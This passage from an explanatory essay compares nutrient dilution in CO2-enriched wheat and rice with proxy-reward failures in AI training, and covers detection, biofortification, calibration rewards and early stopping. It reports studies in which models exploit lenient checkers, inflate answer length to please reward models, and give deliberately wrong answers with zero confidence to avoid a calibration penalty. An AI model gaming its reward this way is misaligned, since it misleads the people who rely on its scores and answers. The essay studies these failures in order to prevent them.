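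The crop evidence supports dilution, which probably accounts for much of the loss of zinc, iron and protein. There is little evidence for diversion; to show it, researchers would have to find something that both starch and zinc need and that the extra starch used up. Some losses seem to come from separate side effects of CO2, such as poorer transport of minerals into the grain, and these fit none of the three routes. Exploitation plays no part, because the grain really is heavier and weighing it does not change how the plants grow.

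AI training can involve all three. The legal model that Sahoo and Shenk trained may be a case of diversion, in which long legal-sounding prose used up the space the answer needed. If so, asking for the answer first should bring most of the answers back. Sahoo and Shenk recommend that change but have not reported testing it.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes the exploitation of flawed checkers in a setting where the researchers could calculate the true score exactly. They trained a model for 150 steps against a checker that gave credit too easily. By the end, the checker's score was 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. A second checker rewarded the model for citing the items it needed but did not penalise it for citing others. The model cited 7.4 items on average instead of 6.1, and ended with a checker's score of 0.974 and a true score of 0.692.

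The checkers clearly scored the model higher than its true score, but the falls in the true score are less certain. The test had only 96 cases, and two training runs with the exact score as the reward ended 0.067 apart, slightly more than the larger of the two falls.

### An AI case of dilution

Suppose a model answers a question in 400 words that contain 12 useful claims. After further training, it answers the same question in 600 words with 15 useful claims. The number of useful claims has risen by 25%, but the number per 100 words has dropped from 3 to 2.5, or by 16.7%. The formula for grain gives the same result, because the answer has 1.25 times as many claims and is 1.5 times as long, and 1.25 / 1.5 = 0.833.

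Whether this is a loss depends on the reader. Someone who reads the whole answer learns more than before. But if the claims are evenly spread, someone who stops after 400 words gets 10 claims instead of 12, much as a person who eats a fixed amount of bread gets fewer nutrients. Unlike the eater, the reader can make up for some of this by skimming, and a good writer helps by putting the most useful claims first.

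Something similar happens without any training. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for short biographies of 183 people and changed only the requested length. In biographies of about 100 words, 94.5% of the factual claims were correct, compared with 90.5% at about 500 words. If both versions made the same number of claims per word, the longer ones contained about 4.8 times as many correct claims and 8.6 times as many wrong ones.

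This is the closest AI parallel to a FACE trial. The researchers changed one condition, the output grew, and the share of it that was correct fell, although no reward was involved. They also tested three possible causes:

- Early mistakes might lead to later ones. But when the researchers put a deliberate error in the first sentence, the rest of the biography was no less accurate.
- A long text might make it harder for the model to stay accurate. But a 200-word section about a person's career was about equally accurate after 100 words on another topic and after 400.
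- The model might run out of facts it knows well. If so, 400 words on one topic should contain more errors than 200 words on each of two topics. They did, by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

The third explanation resembles the one for grain, in which the supply of zinc does not keep up with that of starch. However, the longer biographies may be more accurate than they appear. Zhao and colleagues checked the claims automatically against Wikipedia and Google, and longer biographies probably include more obscure details, some of which may be true but hard to find. The comparison between one topic and two has the same weakness.

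Finished models offer looser examples. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) compared two models trained to reason at length with related models that lacked this training. QwQ-32B made 25% more correct claims per answer than Qwen 2.5 32B, but 38.3% of its claims were correct, compared with 51.4% for Qwen 2.5 32B. DeepSeek-R1 made fewer correct claims per answer than DeepSeek-V3 (27.0 compared with 30.7), and a smaller share of its claims were correct (44.7% compared with 55.0%). The first pair could be a case of dilution, like the field with a large yield gain, but the second could not, because the number of correct claims also fell. Neither is a matched comparison, since the models in each pair differ in more than one part of their training.

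### Why rewards can favour longer answers

Dilution becomes a training problem when the reward favours length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter model against reward models based on three sets of preferences. On one set, people's choices between long answers to questions, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens during training. When the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. On the other two sets, 27% and 53% remained.

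The 2% figure is shaky, because few answers from before and after training were of similar length. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, 15% of the gain remained. A more telling experiment replaced the reward model with a reward based only on closeness to a target length. AI judges preferred the resulting model's answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training. The judges may have favoured long answers, but that can't be the whole explanation, because picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave even longer text, which won only 48% of the time.

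Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) studied what such judges respond to in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. They divide an answer's quality into the amount of information it contains, which tends to grow with length, and qualities such as correctness and consistency, which do not depend on length. GPT-4, as the judge, preferred detailed answers to ordinary ones and ordinary answers to concise ones. But an answer pasted three times in a row did worse than the original, so the judge was responding largely to total information. In the invented example, it would probably prefer the answer with 15 claims to the one with 12, and a reader with enough time might agree. But the measure leaves out the burden the extra words place on other readers.

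Not all reward models still favour wordy answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older reward model did, while some of the best recent ones overcorrect and penalise them. Training can still make answers much longer. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard training doubled the average answer length of an 8-billion-parameter model from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With a modified reward, the average stayed at 1,178 tokens while the model's score on a chat benchmark rose from 77.2 to 92.8, so the extra length was evidently not needed for better answers.

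### What happens when the measure changes?

The main difference between crops and AI training is that the choice of measure can change the result of training. Researchers running a FACE plot could record protein, straw or nothing at all, and the grain would contain the same amount of zinc. Measuring a finished AI model doesn't change it either, but if developers use the measure as a reward during training, it affects which answers become more likely.

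Chen, Kulikov and colleagues ran this test on a model with 8 billion parameters. They rewarded it for different combinations of accuracy (the share of claims that were correct), detail (the number of correct claims) and relevance (whether an AI judge preferred its answer to the original model's). The last column of the table shows how often a different, stronger judge preferred the trained model's answers.

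| Reward | Claims that were correct | Correct claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Rewarding detail as well as accuracy improved both, but the answers became less relevant because the model learned to add true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was gave one line about an immigration attorney and then a long list of correct facts about immigration law. When the researchers rewarded relevance instead of detail, an automatic judge preferred the new answers to the original ones. All these scores come from automatic judges, and no people checked them, but the scores differ widely between rewards.

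The same thing happens with images, and what is lost depends on the reward. *MEND* (2026) trained an image generator on a score for beauty, which rose from 5.2 to 9.7 while every other measure of quality collapsed. When it used PickScore, a prediction of which images people prefer, the other quality scores improved, but the images became much less varied.

Changing the reward also lets researchers measure a loss that crop trials cannot. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* distinguishes two ways to measure the loss from using a proxy. One can compare the result with the starting point, or with the best result that the true objective would have produced. The model trained against the lenient checker ended 0.064 below its starting point. It also ended 0.204 below the 0.871 average of models trained on a better reward, the exact score. A FACE trial allows only the first comparison, between grain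 grown in raised CO2 and grain grown in ordinary air, because researchers have no better measure to give the plants.

In a FACE plot, CO2 is a common cause of the higher yield and the lower zinc concentration, although the extra growth itself causes part of the fall in zinc. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the term "Goodhart effect" for cases in which optimisation breaks the link between a measure and a goal, so a FACE result is not one. However, they also describe people who act on a common cause to raise a measure, such as a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills. A greenhouse grower who buys CO2 to get heavier tomatoes does much the same. Wang and Huang assume that an AI system's behaviour responds to how it is evaluated, and argue that alignment training would otherwise be useless, but wheat in a FACE plot does not respond to how it is evaluated.

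### Does a larger dose bring a larger loss?

Researchers usually assume that nutrient levels fall in roughly a straight line as CO2 rises to 550 ppm. If they do, a trial at a moderate CO2 level gives a fair idea of what a higher level would do.

In AI training, it is not safe to assume that a proxy and true quality will keep rising together. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model was trained to answer medical questions and rewarded for meeting a list of criteria. Its score on those criteria, the proxy, rose along with a separate score for true quality for about 240 steps. True quality then peaked at 31.2% and declined, averaging 28.2% over the last 200 of the 600 steps, while the proxy climbed to 72%. Checking only the first 240 steps would have missed this decline. In a parallel experiment on science questions, true quality fell by 22 points from its peak.

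Wahi points out that a rise and fall is only one possible shape. The graphs also measure different things, since the straight line for crops shows the concentration of one nutrient, which yield doesn't measure, while the AI curves usually show overall quality. These can behave differently even in the same system, as in the earlier recommendation example. For people short of calories, the overall benefit of extra CO2 might also rise and then fall, as the gain from more food shrinks and the loss of zinc continues. Nobody has measured such a curve, so we don't know whether crops and AI differ as much as their usual graphs suggest.

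### Is selection for yield a closer parallel?

Breeding wheat for yield is a closer parallel to AI training than growing it in free-air CO2 enrichment (FACE) experiments. Like AI training, breeding produces many variants and keeps those that score well, so changing what breeders select for changes the wheat. Varieties bred for zinc, for example, contain more of it. In a FACE experiment, measuring something other than yield would not change the crop.

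Popular accounts often mix up the two crop cases, high-yielding varieties and rising CO2. CGIAR, an international partnership for agricultural research, describes a 2004 study that found that nutrient levels across 43 foods fell between 1950 and 1999 and attributed the decline to high-yielding varieties. CGIAR then says that recent studies have identified rising CO2 as "the true villain". Scientific American's *Vanishing Nutrients* makes the weaker claim that CO2 also contributes. The stronger claim is wrong for wheat, because the modern variety at Rothamsted contained much less zinc and iron than the old one grown beside it in the same air.

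Breeders rarely push yield alone to its limit, because a new variety takes years and they reject lines that catch diseases or bake badly. An AI training run can push a proxy much further before anyone looks at the result. This difference matters because Neth shows that if an omitted property competes with the proxy, and losing all of that property would leave people worse off than they are now, then pushing the proxy to its limit must eventually make them worse off. Wheat with almost no zinc would probably meet the second condition, but breeders stop far short of producing it.

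The breeding evidence is also less consistent than the FACE evidence, since the loss of zinc seems to depend on which parents the breeders used. That inconsistency may make breeding a better guide to AI, where the result also depends on the starting model and the choice of training problems.

### The case for and against the analogy

The best argument for the analogy is that the crop case involves a real loss without any cheating. A scale weighs the wheat accurately, and the grain still contains less zinc. The biographies by GPT-4o are a direct AI counterpart, and the likely cause is the same, a limited supply of something that the extra output needs. Discussions of AI rewards tend to concentrate on models that exploit errors in the measure, which may lead developers to think that an accurate measure is safe. The distinction between total content and concentration also applies to AI, because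 a developer who tracks only the number of correct claims, or only the share of claims that are correct, can miss half of what has changed.

But the analogy leaves out the part of AI training that worries people most. CO2 does not search for ways to raise yield, so the crop trials contain no evidence about how strong optimisation finds errors in a measure, or how the damage changes as optimisation gets stronger. The trials might even be falsely reassuring, because a loss of a few per cent that grows in a straight line is much easier to manage than a score that improves for 240 steps and then gets worse. AI researchers can also run the relevant experiments directly, and have done so. A developer who wants to know whether a reward harms accuracy will learn far more from training a model with and without that reward than from the crop trials.

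The objection rules out using the crop results as evidence about AI. They should not change anyone's estimate of how often rewards cause losses, or how large those losses are. The crop case can still illustrate dilution and a well-designed comparison, because neither use requires an optimiser.

No published work seems to compare CO2-enriched crops with AI training, though a search could have missed it. The closest work consists of general theories of why measures fail. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, for example, proposes a single mechanism for failures in economics, academia, machine learning and ecology. It covers systems that pursue goals, which would include a breeding programme but not a free-air CO2 enrichment (FACE) plot.

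## How can such losses be found and prevented?

Researchers can find such losses by directly measuring the property that the proxy measure leaves out, in enough samples to detect a change of a few per cent. Preventing them is harder. Breeders and AI developers can add the missing property to what they select for. AI developers can also revise a reward, limit what a system changes or stop training early. All of these methods require some knowledge of what the proxy leaves out or how far it can be wrong.

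### How a small trial misses a real loss

Suppose extra CO2 lowers the zinc in wheat by 5%, and a trial has four enriched plots and four untreated ones. Zinc also varies between plots for other reasons, with a standard deviation of, say, 10% of the average. The difference between the two group averages then has a standard error (its typical chance error) of

10% × √(2/4) = 7.1%

Researchers usually call a difference significant only if it is at least about twice its standard error, which here means 14%. If the true loss is 5%, only about one trial in ten will measure a loss that large. The other nine would report no significant change, which a reader could easily take to mean no loss. The trial that found a significant loss would also mislead, because the loss it measured would be at least 2.8 times the true one. A large effect from a single small trial therefore deserves as much caution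 as a null result.

Each treatment needs about 16(s/d)² plots to have an 80% chance of detecting a loss d, where s is the standard deviation between plots. In this example s is twice d, so each treatment needs about 64 plots, far more than a FACE site has. Analysing more grain from the same plots doesn't solve the problem, because it reduces laboratory error but not the differences between plots.

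Pooling many comparisons helps to detect such losses. Myers and colleagues usually had only four plots per treatment in each comparison, but 64 comparisons for wheat. If each had a standard error of 7.1% and all were independent, their average would have a standard error of only 0.9%. The actual interval for zinc was wider than this implies, at about 3.4 percentage points either side of the estimate, but still narrow enough to show a loss, estimated at 9.3%.

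### Which nutrients to measure

Results for zinc and iron can't be used to predict changes in other nutrients, which respond differently to CO2. Raju and colleagues found too little evidence to estimate the effect on selenium in grain, and almost no direct evidence on iodine. Extra CO2 could plausibly lower iodine levels, because it reduces the flow of water that carries iodine through the plant. The lack of evidence on iodine is a serious gap because too little iodine in the diet is a leading preventable cause of impaired cognitive development.

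Phytic acid also belongs on the list because it hinders zinc absorption. Raju and colleagues describe a field experiment in which extra CO2 raised phytic acid by about 8% in rice but lowered it in wheat. If zinc in that rice fell by 3.3%, the average that Myers and colleagues found, the ratio of phytic acid to zinc would rise by nearly 12%. Measuring zinc alone might then understate how much usable zinc people lose.

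Testing more nutrients also produces more false alarms. If a laboratory tests 20 nutrients that haven't changed, and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant change at the usual 5% level. Researchers should confirm any surprising result, such as the reported rise in lead, in new samples.

### Testing a model before and after training

AI developers can do the same by running a broad set of tests on a model before and after training. The tests should cover qualities the reward doesn't measure, such as factual accuracy or willingness to disagree with the user. Unlike the score for lawyerly style, they should not share features with the reward.

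Small samples can hide losses here too. Suppose training lowers a model's accuracy on factual questions from 70% to 68%. If the developers used different questions before and after training, they would need more than 8,000 each time for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If they used the same questions both times, they would need far fewer. About 1,200 would be enough if, for example, 4% of the answers changed from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right.

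If developers test only one training run, they can't tell whether the reward caused the drop or the run happened to go badly, however many questions they use. In the earlier experiment with lenient checkers, two runs with the same reward ended 0.067 apart. Developers therefore need several training runs, just as crop researchers need several plots.

### Breeding wheat and rice for zinc

Biofortification means raising a crop's nutrient concentration through breeding, genetic engineering or fertiliser. HarvestPlus, an international biofortification programme, set targets for wheat of 38 mg of zinc and 59 mg of iron per kilogram, which are meant to supply about 30% of people's requirements. In the 2026 survey by Devkota and colleagues, 38.9% of bread wheat samples reached the zinc target and only 7.7% reached the iron target.

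Varieties bred for more zinc do better, as the survey's figures show.

| Bread wheat | Ordinary varieties | Varieties bred for zinc |
|---|---|---|
| Median yield (kg per hectare) | 3,130 | 3,352 |
| Median zinc (mg per kg) | 29.8 | 35.3 |
| Median iron (mg per kg) | 34.0 | 40.8 |
| Median protein | 11.7% | 14.0% |
| Samples that reached the zinc target | 24.0% | 44.7% |
| Samples that reached the iron target | 1.4% | 2.0% |

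There is no sign that the high-zinc wheat varieties yield less than the ordinary ones. Breeders cross high-zinc parents with high-yielding lines, and those lines may be better than the ordinary varieties in the comparison, so this doesn't mean that more zinc raises yield. The high-zinc varieties also contained more iron and protein, which often rise with zinc in wheat.

Usable zinc may have increased less than total zinc. Median phytate was about 8% higher in the zinc varieties, though this difference was not statistically clear and came from only 20 samples of those varieties. If the difference is real, the ratio of zinc to phytate rose by about 10%, while zinc alone rose by 18.5%.

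Results also vary between varieties. In Indian field trials, *Agronomic biofortification of genetically biofortified wheat genotypes* found 14.1% more zinc in one biofortified wheat than in the local variety, but only 7.5% more in another.

Rice breeders can choose from plants that vary widely in zinc content. *Improving Rice Zinc Biofortification Success Rates Through Genetic and Crop Management Approaches* (Nakandalage, Nicolas and colleagues, 2016) reports 13.5 to 58.4 mg of zinc per kilogram of brown rice in a large international collection, with an average of 25.4 mg. Yet the first zinc-enriched rice variety, released in Bangladesh in 2013, reportedly contained 20 to 22 mg, which was below the collection's average and well short of the HarvestPlus target of 30 mg.

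Breeding for zinc is difficult partly because a plant's zinc depends on where it grows as well as on its genes. In almost all the wheat studies that Devkota and colleagues reviewed, growing conditions and their interaction with variety explained more of the variation in zinc than variety alone did. A breeder who picks the plant with the most zinc may therefore be picking it partly because it grew in better soil.

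Genetic engineering has produced larger gains. According to Ainsworth and colleagues, polished rice from engineered lines contains two to three times as much zinc as commercial varieties, which would much more than make up for the loss from CO2. Iron content has risen two- to fivefold but is still below its breeding target.

### Would biofortified crops keep their advantage?

A crop variety can provide more zinc at high CO2 by starting with more or by losing less. Myers and colleagues found that 18 rice varieties differed in how much zinc (P = 0.04) and iron (P = 0.03) they lost, so breeders may be able to select for smaller losses. But the study had only 31 rice comparisons, fewer than two per variety on average. The smallest measured loss was probably due partly to chance, so breeders would have to test that variety again before relying on it. Farmers also choose seed for its price, taste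 and yield.

If wheat bred for zinc lost the same 9.3% as the wheat in the FACE trials, its median zinc would fall from 35.3 to 32.0 mg per kilogram. That is still more than ordinary wheat contains today, but 6 mg below the target of 38 mg. To meet the target at 550 ppm of CO2, a variety would need to contain about 42 mg now.

It is unclear whether biofortified wheat would lose the same share. Devkota and colleagues had too few data in their survey to analyse the effect of CO2, and *Preventing and Controlling Zinc Deficiency Across the Life Course* notes that the performance of biofortified varieties depends on the environment and how farmers manage the crop. Nakandalage and colleagues speculate that the extra sugar in plants grown at high CO2 suppresses genes for zinc transporters. If so, varieties whose extra zinc comes from very active transporters might lose more than others.

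Researchers could compare nutrient losses in biofortified and ordinary varieties by growing them side by side at both CO2 levels. The trial would have to be large because comparing two losses involves more chance error than measuring one. Detecting a 5-point difference between the losses would take about twice as many plots per group as detecting a single 5% loss.

### What fertiliser can add

Zinc fertiliser works faster than breeding. Devkota and colleagues found that 66.4% of samples from released bread wheat varieties reached the zinc target with fertiliser, compared with 28.5% without. Spraying zinc on the leaves raised grain zinc by an average of 54% over standard fertiliser, several times the loss from CO2. Applying zinc and iron to the soil raised grain zinc by only 32%, but also raised yield by 26%. The survey showed some publication bias, so the true gains may be smaller. Farmers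 also have to pay for the treatment every season.

Other fertilisers can help or harm. Grain zinc tended to fall when farmers applied more than 45 kg of phosphorus per hectare, and phytate rose sharply above 90 kg. Adding more nitrogen does not reliably reduce the zinc loss caused by higher CO2. Al-Hadeethi and colleagues found that rice lost 4.8% of its zinc at medium nitrogen levels but showed no significant loss at high levels. Wheat lost 8.4% without nitrogen fertiliser and 12.1% at medium levels.

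Zinc may help protect protein. In *Luxury Zinc Supply Prevents the Depression of Grain Nitrogen Concentrations in Rice*, two rice varieties with an ample zinc supply kept their grain nitrogen under extra CO2. The experiment had only three replicates per treatment, so other researchers should repeat it with more.

### Rewarding a model for honest confidence

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. A reward based only on correctness ignores stated confidence. It also gives zero for both a wrong guess and "I don't know", so the model loses nothing by guessing.

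Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added calibration to the reward. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting. With 90% confidence, a correct answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one costs 0.81.

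If the model has a probability p of being right, its average reward is highest when its stated confidence q equals p, and that reward is p². With a 60% chance of being right, its average reward is 0.36 if it states 60% confidence and 0.20 if it states 100%. Because p² increases with p, the model also gets the highest average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. Damani and colleagues prove that the reward encourages both accuracy and calibration.

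Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions that each required facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, in percentage points.

| Reward | Accuracy on the training task | Calibration error on the training task | Accuracy on six other question sets | Calibration error on six other question sets |
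|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Correct answers only | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Correct answers and calibration | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

Rewarding only correct answers made calibration worse on the other question sets, but calibration error fell on the training task. It apparently fell because the model was right more often, not because its confidence became a better guide to which answers were right. Its calibration errors of 37 and 46 points almost exactly equal its shares of wrong answers, as they would if it reported near certainty on every answer. Developers who tested only the training task would have missed the worse calibration on the other sets.

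The added term lowered accuracy on the training task by less than one point. Damani and colleagues had also told the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, so they checked whether this instruction explained the improvement. The instruction reduced the error of the model trained only for correct answers by just 3 points, from 37 to 34. The model trained with the new reward had an error of only 9 points even without the analysis, so the reward accounted for most of the improvement.

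The new reward did not fully solve the problem. The error on unfamiliar questions was still large, at 21 points, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. In a mathematics version of the experiment, extra training on examples of uncertainty analysis improved calibration further, but accuracy on other subjects fell from 47.8% in the original model to 43.8%.

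### How an added term can backfire

Giving the calibration term too much weight can encourage a model to give up on questions it would probably get wrong. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) multiplied this squared term by a number k. When k is 2, a model that honestly states its confidence p earns p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative whenever p is below one half. It can get zero instead by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence.

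A 3-billion-parameter model did roughly that. The table shows its accuracy on questions like those that Damani and colleagues used.

| Questions | Correct answers only | Calibration term, k = 1 | Calibration term, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 62.7% | 63.2% | 53.0% |
| Medium | 42.5% | 41.8% | 23.2% |
| Hard | 21.0% | 20.3% | 9.6% |

Sometimes the model replied "Unknown" with zero confidence. Some users might prefer that to a guess, but the model no longer correctly answered more than half of the hard questions it had previously got right. With k = 2, accuracy barely changed on one set of mathematics problems and fell almost to zero on another. Testing only on the first set would have suggested the reward was safe.

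The form of the penalty term also matters. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests using the absolute difference between confidence and correctness, without squaring it. This would encourage the overconfidence the penalty is meant to prevent, because a model with a 70% chance of being right would lose 0.42 on average by stating 70% confidence but only 0.30 by stating 100%.

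The same paper points out that a calibration penalty requires the correct answer, which open-ended tasks usually lack. Developers could instead check whether a model gives the same answer repeatedly, but that is another proxy, since a model can make the same mistake every time.

### Limiting change and updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied what people can do when a proxy has to leave out some attributes. One option is to make the robot hold every omitted attribute at its starting level. Then, if the proxy values the measured attributes as people do, any increase in the proxy is an equal increase in true value.

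This can also block useful changes. In the earlier recommendation example, a robot that started at (1, 1, 7, 7) could not improve anything, because those values already reach the constraint's limit and the robot is not allowed to lower the last two attributes. Attributes that nobody has identified are also hard to hold constant. Researchers have proposed penalising all large changes to the world instead, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to be hard to do reliably.

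Another option is to update the proxy as conditions change. At each check, people choose the attributes that would add the most value for the limited resources they use. At (1, 1, 7, 7), those are the first two, because raising a low attribute uses less of those resources. At (5, 5, 5, 5), the best state, all four are equal and the robot should stop. If it has already reached about (6, 6, 3.7, 3.7), people should switch the proxy to the last two.

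Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this approach improves true value at each step until the attributes competing for a place in the proxy are equally worth raising. The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The robot lowers an omitted attribute only to make room for a gain in a measured one. Otherwise a tiny gain could come with an enormous loss, and the only safe choice would be to switch the robot off at once.
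- It changes the world slowly compared with how often people check.
- People know which attributes matter most at each check, and the robot does not stop them from changing the proxy.

The last assumption is hard to meet because it requires the designers in the example to notice when community well-being has fallen, and they left it out because it was so hard to measure. An occasional survey might be enough to detect a fall, even if it were too slow and expensive to use as a reward.

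### Stopping before the loss

Developers can also stop training before true reward begins to fall. Karwowski and colleagues treat rewards as directions and worked out when to stop. If the true reward is at most θ degrees from the proxy, a training step is safe as long as it is at most 90 − θ degrees from the proxy. If θ is 30, training should stop once its steps are more than 60 degrees from the proxy. Beyond that angle, each unit of change in behaviour raises the proxy less than half as much as a step straight towards it would. Developers can therefore tell when to stop without measuring true reward during training.

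They do need a reliable upper limit for θ, which they might estimate by comparing the proxy with expert judgements. If the limit is too low, stopping may not help, and if it is too high, they stop sooner than necessary. Even with the correct angle, the method gives up some reward, as it did in the simulations, because it guards against the worst possible true reward. For a large system, the calculation would also be noisy and take a lot of computing power.

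A simpler method is to save copies of the model during training and keep the one that does best on a separate test. But choosing a copy this way also optimises for that test. If 50 copies are equally good and their scores have independent random errors with a standard deviation of one point, the best copy will typically score about 2.2 points above average by chance. A second test, not used to choose the copy, would give a fairer estimate. Keeping an earlier copy also can't fully protect a property that declines from the start of training, as content diversity did in the recommendation example.

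### What testing can still miss

People can't test for a property they haven't thought of. No mineral test could have revealed the 30% loss of folate in rice, for example. Keeping old samples helps because people can test them later for other properties, as researchers did with Rothamsted's stored wheat. Developers can likewise keep copies of a model from each stage of training, then test them when someone suspects a new kind of loss.

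Adding a property to a target can also cause problems in properties that are still left out. Nakandalage and colleagues report that rice plants that take up more zinc also tend to take up more cadmium, a toxic metal. Breeders who selected only for zinc might therefore make the rice less safe, so they should measure cadmium too. AI developers can keep some tests out of the reward, but if they repeatedly use those tests to choose between models, they still select for high scores on those particular questions. Replacing the questions regularly reduces this problem.

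Testing also costs money. A crop trial needs four times as many plots to detect a loss half as large, and experts who grade AI models are expensive. Developers could run automatic tests on every saved copy of a model and pay experts to grade only the few best. But if the automatic tests miss a loss, all the copies the experts grade may already have it.
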